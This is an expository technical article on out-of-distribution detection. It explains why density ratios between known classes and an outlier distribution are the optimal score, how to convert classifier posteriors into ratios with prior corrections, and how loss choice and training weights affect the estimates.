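# Classifier Posteriors as Density Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection

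## The detection problem and why it calls for a density ratio

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that belong to none of the classes in a classifier's training data. An ordinary classifier has no output for such inputs, because it always divides a total probability of one among its K known classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) gives the example of a model trained on cats and dogs that receives a picture of an airplane. If the airplane has a feature that separates cats from dogs, the model may label it a cat or a dog with high confidence.

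The same mistake is more serious in a hospital. Suppose a classifier uses one blood marker to distinguish disease 1 from disease 2, and a patient arrives with a third disease absent from the training data. The detector must either name a known class or reject the input and leave the diagnosis to a doctor.

### Densities, priors and posteriors

A probability density is probability per unit of measurement. If the density of the marker at a reading of 2.0 is 0.30, about 0.3% of patients fall in a window of width 0.01 around that reading. The class-conditional density pₖ(x) is the density within class k alone. Suppose that at 2.0, p₁ = 0.30 for disease 1 and p₂ = 0.10 for disease 2. Index 0 refers to the outlier distribution, which supplies the examples of "none of the known classes". Its density at 2.0 is p₀ = 0.05.

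The class prior πₖ is the probability of class k before anyone reads the marker, and it always refers to some stated population. In this clinic 50% of patients have disease 1, 30% have disease 2 and 20% have something else. The posterior ηₖ(x) is the probability of class k once the reading is known, and Bayes' rule gives it:

ηₖ(x) = πₖ pₖ(x) / Σⱼ πⱼ pⱼ(x), with j running from 0 to K.

At a reading of 2.0, the products of prior and density are 0.15 for disease 1, 0.03 for disease 2 and 0.01 for an outlier. Dividing each by their sum, 0.19, gives posteriors of 0.79, 0.16 and 0.05. The density ratio rₖ(x) = pₖ(x)/p₀(x) leaves out the priors. Here r₁ = 6 and r₂ = 2, so the density at 2.0 is six times as high among patients with disease 1 as among outliers, and twice as high among patients with disease 2.

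A second patient, with a reading of 9.0, shows why the outlier distribution has to enter at all.

| | Reading 2.0 | Reading 9.0 |
|---|---|---|
| p₁ | 0.30 | 0.0003 |
| p₂ | 0.10 | 0.0001 |
| p₀ | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Posterior of disease 1, classifier without an outlier class | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Posterior of an outlier, classifier with an outlier class | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| r₁ | 6 | 0.004 |

A classifier trained only on the two diseases gives disease 1 a probability of 83% for both patients. Its output depends on the reading only through the ratio of p₁ to p₂, which is three to one in both cases. Both densities are a thousand times smaller at 9.0, but this common factor cancels in Bayes' rule, so no threshold on the classifier's confidence can separate the two patients.

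### Two errors and the best trade-off between them

A detector can reject a known input or accept an outlier, and a stricter threshold buys fewer errors of the second kind with more of the first. Take a single known class, so that there is one ratio, r₁. The Neyman–Pearson lemma identifies the best trade-off. Neyman and Pearson, in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, published it in 1933. Fix the share α of known inputs that the detector may reject. Among all rules that keep to that share, none accepts fewer outliers than the rule "accept x when r₁(x) > t", with t set so that the rule rejects exactly the share α. (If many inputs tie at the threshold, a coin flip among them makes up the exact share.)

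A threshold on the density ratio is the best rule because any other rule can be improved by swapping a region it accepts for one it rejects. A region's density ratio is the share of known inputs it holds divided by the share of outliers it holds. Suppose a rule accepts region A, which holds 2% of the known inputs and 4% of the outliers, a ratio of 0.5, and rejects region B, which holds 2% of the known inputs and 0.5% of the outliers, a ratio of 4. Accepting B instead of A keeps the share of accepted known inputs the same and cuts the share of accepted outliers by 3.5 percentage points. A swap of this kind improves any rule that accepts a region with a lower ratio than one it rejects, which a threshold on the ratio never does.

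Putting a price on the errors instead of a limit changes little. With one known class, Bayes' rule becomes

η₀(x) = 1 / (1 + (π₁/π₀) r₁(x)),

which falls steadily as r₁ rises. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, use this form to argue that the ratio is the right score for a Bayesian as well as for a frequentist. The prior decides where the threshold goes and has no effect on the order of the inputs. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, reach the same conclusion for detectors that weigh the two errors by cost.

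However, the Neyman-Pearson lemma applies to testing a simple hypothesis against a simple alternative, where both distributions are fully specified (Encyclopedia of Mathematics, *Neyman-Pearson lemma*). "Anything that is not a known class" does not specify a distribution. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, cite a proof that no test can tell a given distribution from an unspecified outlier distribution better than chance. The choice of p₀ is therefore part of the problem definition, and a detector that is optimal for one p₀ may be poor for another.

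### Measuring a detector by its ranking

Most detectors give each input a score, a single number that is high for inputs that look known. Researchers mostly use two metrics to compare scoring methods.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random known input scores higher than a random outlier, counting ties as one half. If three known inputs score 6, 4.5 and 0.8 and two outliers score 2 and 0.1, the known input scores higher in five of the six pairs, so AUROC is 0.83. A score that ranks inputs at random has an AUROC of 0.5.

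FPR95 is the share of outliers that the detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of known inputs. Some authors, including Paplhám and colleagues, treat the outlier as the positive class, so they report the share of known inputs flagged when the detector catches 95% of outliers. This is a different metric with nearly the same name. Swapping the classes doesn't change AUROC.

Both metrics depend only on the order of the scores. Taking the logarithm of every score, or multiplying them all by ten, doesn't change which input in any pair scores higher or which inputs fall above the 95% threshold. The density ratio gives the best ranking at every error rate, so it maximises AUROC and minimises FPR95. But optimal values of these metrics don't show that estimated ratios are accurate, because estimates that are all ten times too large would achieve the same values as the true ratios.

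Classifier confidence performs poorly on these measures. Li and colleagues tested 14 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with scores such as the largest class probability. FPR95 averaged above 60%. They still consider these scores competitive, because the simple ones tend to match the state of the art on benchmarks. Ambiguous known inputs cause part of the problem. When they compared only the ImageNet photographs that show objects from several classes with outliers, AUROC was around 0.6. A classifier is rightly unsure how to label such a photograph, but that uncertainty doesn't indicate whether the photograph is an outlier.

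### Why one density is not enough

An obvious alternative that needs no outliers is to estimate the density of the known data and reject any input where it is low. Zhang and Wischik accept this as a test of whether a single point is unusual for its distribution. But it is fundamentally flawed as a way of deciding between two distributions, because the value of a density depends on the choice of coordinates.

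Let y = f(x) be an invertible re-expression of the input, such as a change from a scale to its logarithm. Where f stretches the axis, the same probability covers a longer stretch and the density drops. The density of y is p̃(y) = p(x)/|f′(x)|, and in several dimensions the Jacobian determinant, the local change in volume, takes the place of f′. In a ratio this factor appears twice and cancels:

p̃₁(y)/p̃₀(y) = [p₁(x)/|f′(x)|] / [p₀(x)/|f′(x)|] = p₁(x)/p₀(x).

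*Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations* (Kasieczka, Mastandrea and colleagues, 2022) uses the map y = e⁻ˣ to illustrate how a change of coordinates affects densities. We can apply this map to known inputs from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and to outliers from a normal distribution with mean 2 and variance 1.

| | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known density, in x | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
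| Known density, in y | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| Ratio, in x or in y | 7.39 | 1.00 | 0.14 |

Measured in x, the point 0 looks the most normal and 2 the least. In y, the middle point looks the most normal and the other two tie, even though only the coordinates of the inputs have changed. A non-linear map can change the order in this way, but a linear map, such as the usual standardisation to mean zero and unit variance, keeps it because it divides every density by the same constant.

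Kasieczka and colleagues also tested this with trained models. They drew two-dimensional background data from one normal distribution and a signal from a shifted one. Two of their detectors learned from the background alone: a normalizing flow, which is a neural network that computes a density, and an autoencoder, which scores an input by how badly it reconstructs it. The third was a classifier trained to separate pure background from a mixture with 10% signal, and its output odds were the score. All three worked reasonably well in the original coordinates. After a change of coordinates that made the background uniform, the flow and the autoencoder no longer found the signal, and after a different change they systematically discarded it. The classifier performed the same in all three coordinate systems. Kasieczka and colleagues call these cases contrived, and the effect was smaller but not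 negligible on simulated particle-collider data. They also caution that the choice of coordinates can make a network easier to train even where it doesn't affect the true ratio.

Le Lan and Dinh show that a change of coordinates can order points by density in any way, even when the density model is perfect. For a strictly positive density on a convex space and any continuous positive score bounded away from zero, they construct an invertible map after which the density equals that score at every point. The choice of coordinates also matters in practice, they argue, because cameras, image processing and downsampling already re-express the world in ways that engineers chose for purposes other than outlier detection. A density is in effect a ratio to uniform noise in the data's coordinates, and few users would deliberately choose that noise to represent outliers.

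By 2019 researchers knew that deep generative models, networks that learn the distribution of their training data, can give higher density to outliers than to data from that distribution. *WAIC, but Why?* (Choi, Jang and Alemi, 2018) and *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) both reported this. In the second paper, a flow called Glow, trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles from CIFAR-10, scored 3.464 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 test images, where fewer bits mean higher density, and 2.389 on photographs of house numbers from SVHN.

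Zhang and Wischik reproduce this result without a neural network. In their example, known inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and outliers follow one with mean 0 and standard deviation ε. When ε is small, the outliers cluster around zero, where the known density is highest. With ε = 0.1, a short calculation gives the true known density an AUROC of (2/π) arctan 0.1, or about 0.06, far worse than guessing. The density ratio is lowest at zero and rises on both sides, and its AUROC is 0.94. Because the two distributions overlap, its FPR95 is still about 53%, which is the lowest any score can achieve here.

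Some proposed fixes keep the single density. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed testing whether an input's density is typical of the training data rather than whether it is high. This helped in several of the hard cases, but Le Lan and Dinh show that typicality also depends on the coordinates. Fitting the density more closely does not reliably improve detection. When Li and colleagues fitted a mixture of normal distributions to the internal features of an ImageNet classifier, detection improved steadily as they made the fit worse.

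Researchers were still proposing solutions to this problem in 2026. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, cite an AUROC below 10% for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and attribute such failures to entropy, roughly how varied the data are. They add noise to each input before computing its density, adding more when the input is less similar to stored examples of the known data. The method performs about as well when the flow receives only the noise, which suggests that most of its performance comes from the comparison with stored examples.

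The ratio needs no density model at all. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Class Ratio Estimation*, train a classifier to tell known inputs from a comparison sample and read the ratio off its output by Bayes' rule. For K known classes the user has to supply three things:

- A classifier with K + 1 outputs, the extra one being a background class trained on outliers.
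- A correction for the class priors. In the clinic, at a reading of 2.0, the posteriors of disease 1 and of an outlier stand at 15 to 1, while the density ratio is 6; the remaining factor of 2.5 is the prior of disease 1 divided by that of an outlier.
- A sample of outliers, which fixes p₀. The Neyman–Pearson guarantee covers the distribution behind that sample and no other.

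## Turning classifier outputs into density ratios

The prior correction from the clinic example works for any number of classes and any kind of input. Yu, Jin and Ermon (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Multi-distribution Density Ratio Estimation*, derive it for many distributions at once. They use the last class as the reference distribution, which corresponds to class 0 here.

### The conversion formula

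Bayes' rule gives the posteriors of class k and of the outlier class the same denominator, m(x) = Σⱼ πⱼ pⱼ(x), which is the density of all training inputs taken together:

ηₖ(x) = πₖ pₖ(x) / m(x)

η₀(x) = π₀ p₀(x) / m(x)

Dividing the upper equation by the lower one removes m(x):

ηₖ(x)/η₀(x) = (πₖ/π₀) · (pₖ(x)/p₀(x)).

The last factor is the density ratio. Multiplying both sides by π₀/πₖ isolates it:

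rₖ(x) = (π₀/πₖ) · (ηₖ(x)/η₀(x)).

Here π is the class prior under which the classifier was trained, which may differ from the class frequencies in deployment. The learned posteriors depend on the training prior, so using any other prior fails to cancel it and leaves the ratio for class k wrong by a constant factor. The formula also requires η₀(x) > 0, so outliers must be possible at x.

The inverse formula recovers the posteriors from the ratios. Dividing the numerator and denominator of Bayes' rule by p₀(x) turns every density into a ratio:

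ηₖ(x) = πₖ rₖ(x) / Σⱼ πⱼ rⱼ(x), with r₀ = 1 and j running from 0 to K.

Most classifiers compute their probabilities from logits, the raw outputs zₖ of the last layer. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by their sum, so ηₖ/η₀ = exp(zₖ − z₀). Taking logarithms of the conversion formula then gives

log rₖ(x) = zₖ(x) − z₀(x) + log(π₀/πₖ).

Using the logit difference zₖ − z₀ is safer in code than dividing by η₀. In 32-bit arithmetic, η₀ rounds to zero once z₀ is roughly 100 below the largest logit, so the division fails, while zₖ − z₀ stays finite.

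Suppose a training set has 5,000 examples of class A, 500 of class B and 10,000 outliers. Every example has the same weight in the loss, so we can use the counts in place of the priors. For some input x, the classifier outputs 0.20 for A, 0.20 for B and 0.60 for an outlier.

| | Class A | Class B | Outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 5,000 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Posterior at x | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
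| Posterior divided by η₀ | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Prior correction π₀/πₖ | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| Density ratio rₖ | 0.67 | 6.7 | 1 |

At x, A and B have equal posteriors, but the density ratio for B is ten times as high because the training set has ten times as many examples of A as of B. The outlier class has the largest posterior only because outliers outnumber B by twenty to one in training. Relative to the size of each group, inputs like x are 6.7 times as common in B as among the outliers.

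The inverse formula confirms the result. Multiplying the counts by the ratios gives 3,333 for A, 3,333 for B and 10,000 for the outliers, and dividing each product by their sum returns 0.20, 0.20 and 0.60.

The ratio between two known classes needs no extra model, because p₀ cancels:

rᵢ(x)/rⱼ(x) = pᵢ(x)/pⱼ(x).

In the example, r_B/r_A = 10. Yu and colleagues recommend storing only the ratios to one reference distribution, because estimates from a separate model for every pair of classes could be inconsistent. For example, the estimated ratio of A to B times that of B to the outliers might not equal that of A to the outliers.

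### What a softmax over known classes leaves open

A plain classifier for K known classes has no z₀ to subtract. Its posterior for class k is exp(zₖ)/Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), with the sum over the known classes only. Adding the same function c(x) to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator by exp(c(x)), which cancels. For example, logits of 2 and 1 give posteriors of 0.73 and 0.27, and so do logits of 12 and 11. The training loss depends on the logits only through these posteriors, so it is the same for every choice of c(x).

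Training does determine the differences between logits. With perfect posteriors,

zᵢ(x) − zⱼ(x) = log(πᵢ pᵢ(x) / πⱼ pⱼ(x)),

which gives K − 1 independent ratios among the known classes. A detector needs K ratios, because it also has to know how the known classes compare with p₀. In the example, a classifier trained only on A and B would output 0.5 for each at x. Correcting for the priors gives r_B/r_A = 10. Ratios of 0.67 and 6.7 fit this output, but so do ratios of 0.001 and 0.01, which would make x a near-certain outlier under most priors. A classifier with an outlier output is free of this ambiguity: adding c(x) to all K + 1 logits doesn't change zₖ − z₀.

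Some detectors nevertheless read a density from the logits of a K-class classifier, which requires an assumption about c(x). With perfect training, exp(zₖ) = exp(c(x)) πₖ pₖ(x), where πₖ is now the share of class k among the known inputs. Summing over the classes and taking the logarithm gives

log Σₖ exp(zₖ(x)) = log p_known(x) + c(x),

where p_known is the density of all known classes together. The left-hand side is, up to sign, the energy score that Liu and colleagues proposed for OOD detection in 2020. It orders inputs by density if c(x) is constant, but ordinary training doesn't enforce this. For the two pairs of logits above, the left-hand side is 2.3 and 12.3, although the posteriors are identical.

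In *CONJNORM*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2024) state the condition in terms of normalising constants. They treat exp(zₖ) as a class density that must still be divided by a constant to integrate to one. With equal class priors, the energy score tracks the density only if this constant is the same for every class, which they note may not hold in practice. The GEM method instead assumes that each class's features are normally distributed, with one covariance matrix shared by all classes. In a small example in the paper, the GEM score matched the true density well for a mixture of normal distributions, but noticeably less well when the mixture included a gamma distribution. Peng and colleagues' method allows a wider family of distributions, chooses among them by searching over one parameter, and estimates the normalising constants by sampling. The user must still assume that each class's features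 follow a distribution in that family.

Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *Your Classifier Can Be Secretly a Likelihood-Based OOD Detector*, build the assumption into the network. They scale each feature vector to length one, which places it on the unit sphere, and model each class by a von Mises–Fisher distribution. Its density peaks in one direction μₖ and falls off with the angle from μₖ at a rate set by a concentration κ. If all classes have the same κ, they share a normalising constant. With equal priors, the logarithm of the softmax denominator is then the log density of the features plus a constant. They extend this to unequal priors by weighting each class's term in the sum.

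In the paper's tests with ImageNet as the known data, the method's FPR95 averaged 15% on three sets of clearly different images, against 38% for the energy score of a conventionally trained network. Part of this gain comes from the different training, since CIDER, which also trains with von Mises–Fisher classes but scores inputs by their distance to stored examples, reached 24%. The training objective is still the posterior of the correct class, so a low training loss is not evidence that the features have the assumed distribution.

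Even if the assumption holds, the result is only a single density, and using it to detect outliers implicitly assumes that they are spread evenly over the sphere. Comparing the known classes with a chosen p₀ requires training on examples from p₀.

### Two ways to include the outliers

The direct way is to add a background class. The conversion formula then applies to the K + 1 outputs as they stand.

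The alternative uses two models. A discriminator d(x) estimates the probability that an input is known rather than an outlier, and an ordinary K-class classifier qₖ(x) estimates the class of an input given that it is known. The chain rule of probability combines them:

ηₖ(x) = p(known | x) · p(k | x, known) = d(x) qₖ(x)

η₀(x) = 1 − d(x)

Let ρₖ = πₖ/(1 − π₀) be the share of class k among the known training examples. Substituting the two posteriors into the conversion formula splits the prior correction into two parts:

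rₖ(x) = [π₀/(1 − π₀) · d(x)/(1 − d(x))] · [qₖ(x)/ρₖ].

The left bracket is p_known(x)/p₀(x), the density ratio between all known data and the outliers. Its correction uses only the ratio of known inputs to outliers. The right bracket is pₖ(x)/p_known(x), and its correction uses only the shares of the known classes.

In the example, 5,500 training inputs are known and 10,000 are outliers. The discriminator outputs d = 0.40, so the left bracket is (10,000/5,500) · (0.40/0.60) = 1.21. The two-class classifier outputs 0.5 for each class. Dividing by the shares 10/11 and 1/11 gives 0.55 for A and 5.5 for B. Multiplying these by 1.21 gives 0.67 and 6.7, as before.

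This calculation requires that p_known be the same mixture in both brackets. It often isn't, because developers like to train classifiers on balanced classes. Suppose the two-class classifier had seen equal numbers of A and B, while the discriminator still trained on ten times as many examples of A. At x the classifier would output 1/11 for A and 10/11 for B. Dividing by the new shares of one half and multiplying by 1.21 gives 0.22 and 2.2, which are both too low by a factor of three. If σₖ are the shares in the classifier's training data and ρₖ those in the discriminator's, the right bracket has to be

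(qₖ(x)/σₖ) / Σⱼ ρⱼ qⱼ(x)/σⱼ.

The sum converts one mixture into the other. Here it equals 0.33, and dividing by it restores 0.55 and 5.5.

The two-model design lets a developer keep an existing classifier and replace only the discriminator when the outlier sample changes. However, errors in the two factors may multiply. Hines and Miles (2026) raise this concern about another factored ratio in *Learning density ratios in causal inference using Bregman–Riesz regression*, where they note that fitting the factors separately doesn't directly control the error of the product.

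With cross-entropy, minimising the discriminator's and classifier's losses separately also minimises the loss of the combined K + 1 posteriors, provided both models train on the same data with the same example weights. The cross-entropy loss of an example is the negative logarithm of the probability given to its correct class. For a known example this is −log d − log qₖ, and for an outlier it is −log(1 − d). The combined model's loss is therefore exactly the discriminator's loss plus the classifier's loss on the known examples. For proper losses in general, minimising the two losses separately need not minimise the combined loss.

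Rounding can also be a problem for the discriminator. In 32-bit arithmetic, its output d becomes exactly 1 once its logit s exceeds about 17, so the computed odds d/(1 − d) become infinite. Since the odds equal exp(s), the logarithm of the left bracket can be calculated as s + log(π₀/(1 − π₀)), without computing d.

Either design can also apply the prior correction during training, so that the network outputs the ratio itself. Huk, Steel and Dutta (2025) do this for two classes in *Your copula is a classifier in disguise* to estimate a copula density, which is the joint density of several variables divided by the density they would have if independent. Their model outputs a ratio r, and the loss converts it into a probability r/(ν + r), where ν is the prior probability of the denominator class divided by that of the numerator class. This is the inverse formula with K = 1. For more classes,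 the equivalent step is to add log(πₖ/π₀) to each known class's logit before the softmax during training and omit it afterwards. The difference zₖ − z₀ is then log rₖ.

### Why a classification loss also estimates ratios

The conversion formula is exact for true posteriors, but a trained network outputs estimates η̂ₖ, so the formula gives estimated ratios r̂ₖ. The expected value of a proper loss, such as cross-entropy, is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. In the example, the true posteriors at x are 0.20, 0.20 and 0.60, and the expected cross-entropy is 0.95 if the classifier predicts them exactly and 1.10 if it predicts one third for each class. The difference of 0.15 is the regret, the part of the expected loss that better predictions could remove.

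Low regret means accurate probabilities but not obviously accurate ratios, because the formula divides by η₀. Suppose η₀ is 0.001 and the classifier estimates it as 0.002. Every probability can be within 0.001 of its true value, but the estimated ratios are still about half as large as they should be.

The link between the two errors is the Bregman divergence, a general way to measure the distance from an estimate b to a true value a. Choose a differentiable convex function f, one whose graph lies on or above all its tangents. The divergence is the vertical gap at a between the graph and the tangent drawn at b:

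B_f(a, b) = f(a) − f(b) − ⟨∇f(b), a − b⟩,

where ∇f is the vector of slopes and the angle brackets denote the inner product. The gap is never negative, and for a strictly convex f it is zero only when a = b. With f(a) = ½‖a‖² it is half the squared distance. The regret of a proper loss at a single input is itself a Bregman divergence between η and η̂, with f equal to minus the lowest achievable expected loss. For cross-entropy it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

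Menon and Ong proved in 2016, for two classes with equal priors, that this divergence between posteriors is also a divergence between ratios. Nock, Menon and Ong (2016), in *A scaled Bregman theorem with applications*, restate the identity behind the proof. With one known class and equal priors the posterior is η = r/(1 + r), and for a suitable convex function φ,

(1 + r) · B_φ(η, η̂) = B_ψ(r, r̂), where ψ(r) = (1 + r) φ(r/(1 + r)).

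If the true ratio is r = 2 and the estimate is 1, the posteriors are 2/3 and 1/2, and the cross-entropy regret between them is 0.057. Multiplying by 1 + r = 3 gives 0.170, which matches the divergence computed directly from the ratios.

Nock and colleagues extended the result to many classes as an application of a more general theorem. Their formulas look slightly different because they divide each posterior by a rescaled prior before taking ratios. Yu and colleagues derived a similar result with a simpler proof and for arbitrary priors. At each input,

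B_f(η, η̂) = η₀(x) · B_g(r, r̂),

where r and r̂ are now vectors of K ratios, and g(r) = f(η)/η₀ with η computed from r by the inverse formula. To obtain the regret over the whole training distribution, average both sides with weight m(x). Because m(x) η₀(x) = π₀ p₀(x), the average on the right becomes an average over outliers:

regret = π₀ · E_{p₀}[B_g(r(x), r̂(x))].

Minimising any strictly proper loss is therefore the same as minimising an average divergence between the true and estimated ratios. A developer can estimate the ratios by training an ordinary classifier with standard software, without a special objective.

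The theorem equates two errors but does not bound either one for a particular network and a finite sample. It also concerns an average over the training distribution, so an input region that neither the known data nor the outlier sample covers contributes nothing to the regret. The estimated ratios there can take any value without affecting the loss.

### How the choice of loss affects the estimates

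All strictly proper losses have the same minimiser but penalise errors differently. Hines and Miles connect this difference to the second derivative of the convex function, which weights errors around a given ratio. For two distributions with equal priors, cross-entropy gives a ratio of t the weight 1/(t(1 + t)). In their comparison, least squares gives every ratio the weight 1, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between ratios gives 1/t, and the Itakura–Saito divergence gives 1/t².

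The effect is easiest to see when an estimate is half the true ratio. The penalties below follow from the definitions of the four divergences.

| Divergence between ratios | True ratio 2, estimate 1 | True ratio 100, estimate 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.50 | 1,250 |
| Kullback–Leibler | 0.39 | 19.3 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Itakura–Saito | 0.31 | 0.31 |

Least squares penalises the same relative error 2,500 times as heavily at the larger ratio, so a few outliers in a region of high known density can dominate the fit. The cross-entropy penalty less than doubles, which suits a detector that has to separate ratios near its threshold but has little need to distinguish 50 from 100.

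These divergences do not require a classifier. For one known class, the least-squares error expands to

½ E_{p₀}[(r̂ − r)²] = ½ E_{p₀}[r̂²] − E_{p₁}[r̂] + constant.

The unknown r disappears because averaging r̂ · r over outliers equals averaging r̂ over known inputs. Both remaining terms are averages over samples, so a network can be trained on them directly. Yu and colleagues generalise this step to any strictly convex function of K ratios. Hines and Miles show that for two distributions each such objective has an equivalent classification loss.

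In 2021 Yu and colleagues compared eight objectives on distributions with known ratios. The distributions were five normals with identity covariance and different means, in 2 to 50 dimensions, and the network had two hidden layers of 32 units. They measured error as the mean absolute difference between the true and estimated ratios, averaged over all ten pairs of distributions. They also tested the objectives on CIFAR-10 photographs, using AUROC as the measure.

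| Objective | Error, 2 dimensions | Error, 10 dimensions | Error, 50 dimensions | AUROC, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.044 | 0.061 | 0.098 | 0.854 |
| Brier score | 0.042 | 0.066 | 0.105 | 0.849 |
| Pseudo-spherical score | 0.103 | 0.115 | 0.138 | 0.853 |
| Kullback–Leibler (KLIEP) | 0.051 | 0.074 | 0.123 | 0.828 |
| Power | 0.054 | 0.081 | 0.135 | 0.816 |
| Least squares (LSIF) | 0.073 | 0.109 | 0.158 | 0.801 |
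| Quadratic | 0.148 | 0.218 | 0.254 | 0.804 |
| LogSumExp | 0.231 | 0.184 | 0.193 | 0.782 |
| Untrained network | 1.724 | 1.728 | 1.768 | 0.499 |

The top three rows list proper classification losses. The Brier score is the squared error of the predicted probabilities, and the pseudo-spherical score increases with the probability of the correct class relative to the norm of the probability vector. The next five objectives fit the ratios directly, each with a different convex function. The power objective lies between the Kullback–Leibler and least-squares objectives.

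Cross-entropy had the lowest error in every setting with 5 or more dimensions. In 2 dimensions, the Brier score's error was 0.002 lower, but this difference is smaller than the variation between the three training runs. On CIFAR-10, the differences among the classification losses were also within the variation between runs, while the ratio-fitting objectives scored clearly lower.

The normal distributions are an easy test. Their means lie at distance one from the origin along the first two coordinates, so the logarithm of every true ratio is a linear function of those two coordinates. Going from 2 to 50 dimensions adds 48 coordinates of noise without making the ratios more complex. The distributions also overlap heavily, whereas the distributions of photographs of different objects may hardly overlap.

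The CIFAR-10 test is less like OOD detection than its name suggests. Yu and colleagues divided the ten image classes into three groups and treated each group as a known distribution. The task was to find the members of one group within the reference distribution, which was an equal mixture of all three. The "outliers" for one group were therefore images from the other two, which the network had also seen under their own labels.

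This arrangement doesn't need a background class. If p₀ = (p₁ + p₂ + p₃)/3, then rᵢ is three times the posterior that an ordinary three-class classifier with equal priors would give to group i, so it can't exceed 3. The ambiguity of the K-class softmax disappears because p₀ contains only known classes. The AUROC values can therefore be used to compare objectives for estimating ratios, but not to judge how well any of them detects unfamiliar inputs. The network was also small and came from a software tutorial, so the absolute values don't show what current models achieve.

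Later simulations by Hines and Miles support the ranking of the losses. The problems they simulated come from causal inference, where a density ratio reweights observed data to estimate what would happen under a different treatment policy. They estimated the ratio needed to predict the effect of treating everyone, using 2,000 observations with 20 background variables. The figures are medians over 100 simulated data sets.

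| Divergence | Mean absolute error, neural network | Mean absolute error, boosted trees |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.257 | 0.265 |
| Kullback–Leibler | 0.221 | 0.224 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.209 | 0.171 |
| Itakura–Saito | 0.207 | 0.158 |

Boosted trees add up many small decision trees. For both kinds of model, the error was lower with divergences that put less weight on large ratios. Hines and Miles suggest, as a possible explanation, that least squares overfits the large ratios. In another problem, almost all true ratios lay between 0.82 and 1.21, and the choice of divergence had no clear effect. Hines and Miles recommend cross-entropy or Itakura–Saito when the two distributions overlap poorly, since large ratios are then likely. Detectors often face poor overlap, because an outlier sample may contain few inputs that resemble the known classes.

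## Class priors and when sample counts can replace them

The conversion formula multiplies ηₖ/η₀ by a prior correction, which came from the sample counts in the A/B example. The counts are correct there because of how the developer trained the classifier, but they are wrong under other common ways of training. This difference is easy to miss because people use the word "prior" for several quantities.

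### Population shares, training weights and deployment priors

Suppose the source population is an archive of photographs, 80% from class A and 20% from class B. The outliers come from a different collection, so the archive has no meaningful outlier share.

The training weight ωₖ is class k's share of the total weight given to examples in the training loss. In the A/B example every training example has the same weight, so the counts give training weights of 0.323 for A, 0.032 for B and 0.645 for the outliers. These are very different from the class proportions in the archive.

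The deployment prior is a class's share of the inputs that the detector receives in use. It may differ from the other two priors and may change from month to month.

Only the training weights enter the density ratio. To see why, write the training loss as a weighted sum over classes, with k running from 0 to K:

L = Σₖ ωₖ E_{pₖ}[ℓ(k, η̂(x))].

Here ℓ(k, η̂(x)) is the loss when the classifier predicts the probabilities η̂(x) and the correct class is k. A single input x contributes Σₖ ωₖ pₖ(x) ℓ(k, η̂(x)) to this sum. Dividing the contribution by Σⱼ ωⱼ pⱼ(x), which doesn't depend on the prediction, turns the factors ωₖ pₖ(x) into probabilities that sum to one. The contribution is then proportional to an ordinary expected loss under those probabilities, and a strictly proper loss is lowest when the classifier predicts exactly them:

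ηₖ(x) = ωₖ pₖ(x) / Σⱼ ωⱼ pⱼ(x).

This is Bayes' rule with ω in place of π. The correction is therefore always ω₀/ωₖ:

rₖ(x) = (ω₀/ωₖ) · (ηₖ(x)/η₀(x)).

If class k has nₖ examples and each has weight wₖ in the loss, ωₖ is proportional to nₖwₖ. With equal weights, ω₀/ωₖ equals n₀/nₖ. The derivation doesn't require the counts to reflect a population, so they also work when the developer chose to collect 10,000 outliers. Yu and colleagues draw a sample of a chosen size from each distribution, so the counts determine the training prior by construction. They describe the prior as easy to estimate from the samples, but this set-up has no population share to estimate.

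### The same result in case-control studies

Epidemiologists met this problem long before machine learning researchers did. A case-control study might recruit 500 patients with a disease and 500 people without it, although only 1% of the population has the disease. Logistic regression models the log odds of disease as a linear function of a measurement x, and Bayes' rule splits those log odds into two parts:

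α + βx = log(π₁/π₀) + log(p₁(x)/p₀(x)).

Recruiting people by disease status replaces π₁/π₀ with n₁/n₀ and leaves both densities unchanged. Only the intercept moves:

α_study = α + log(n₁/n₀) − log(π₁/π₀).

In this study the intercept rises by log 99, or about 4.6, while the slope β stays the same. Qin and Zhang (1997), in *A goodness-of-fit test for logistic regression models based on case-control data*, use the equivalent form in which the log density ratio is linear in the data. Subtracting log(n₁/n₀) from the study's log odds gives this log ratio.

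Suppose the fitted odds of disease are 3 to 1 at some reading. The two groups are the same size, so the density ratio is also 3. In a second study with 500 participants who have the disease and 1,000 who are healthy, the fitted odds at the same reading would be 1.5 to 1, and multiplying by 1,000/500 would again give a density ratio of 3. The overall odds of disease in the population are 1 to 99, so the odds at this reading are 3 × 1/99, and a person with this reading has about a 3% chance of having the disease.

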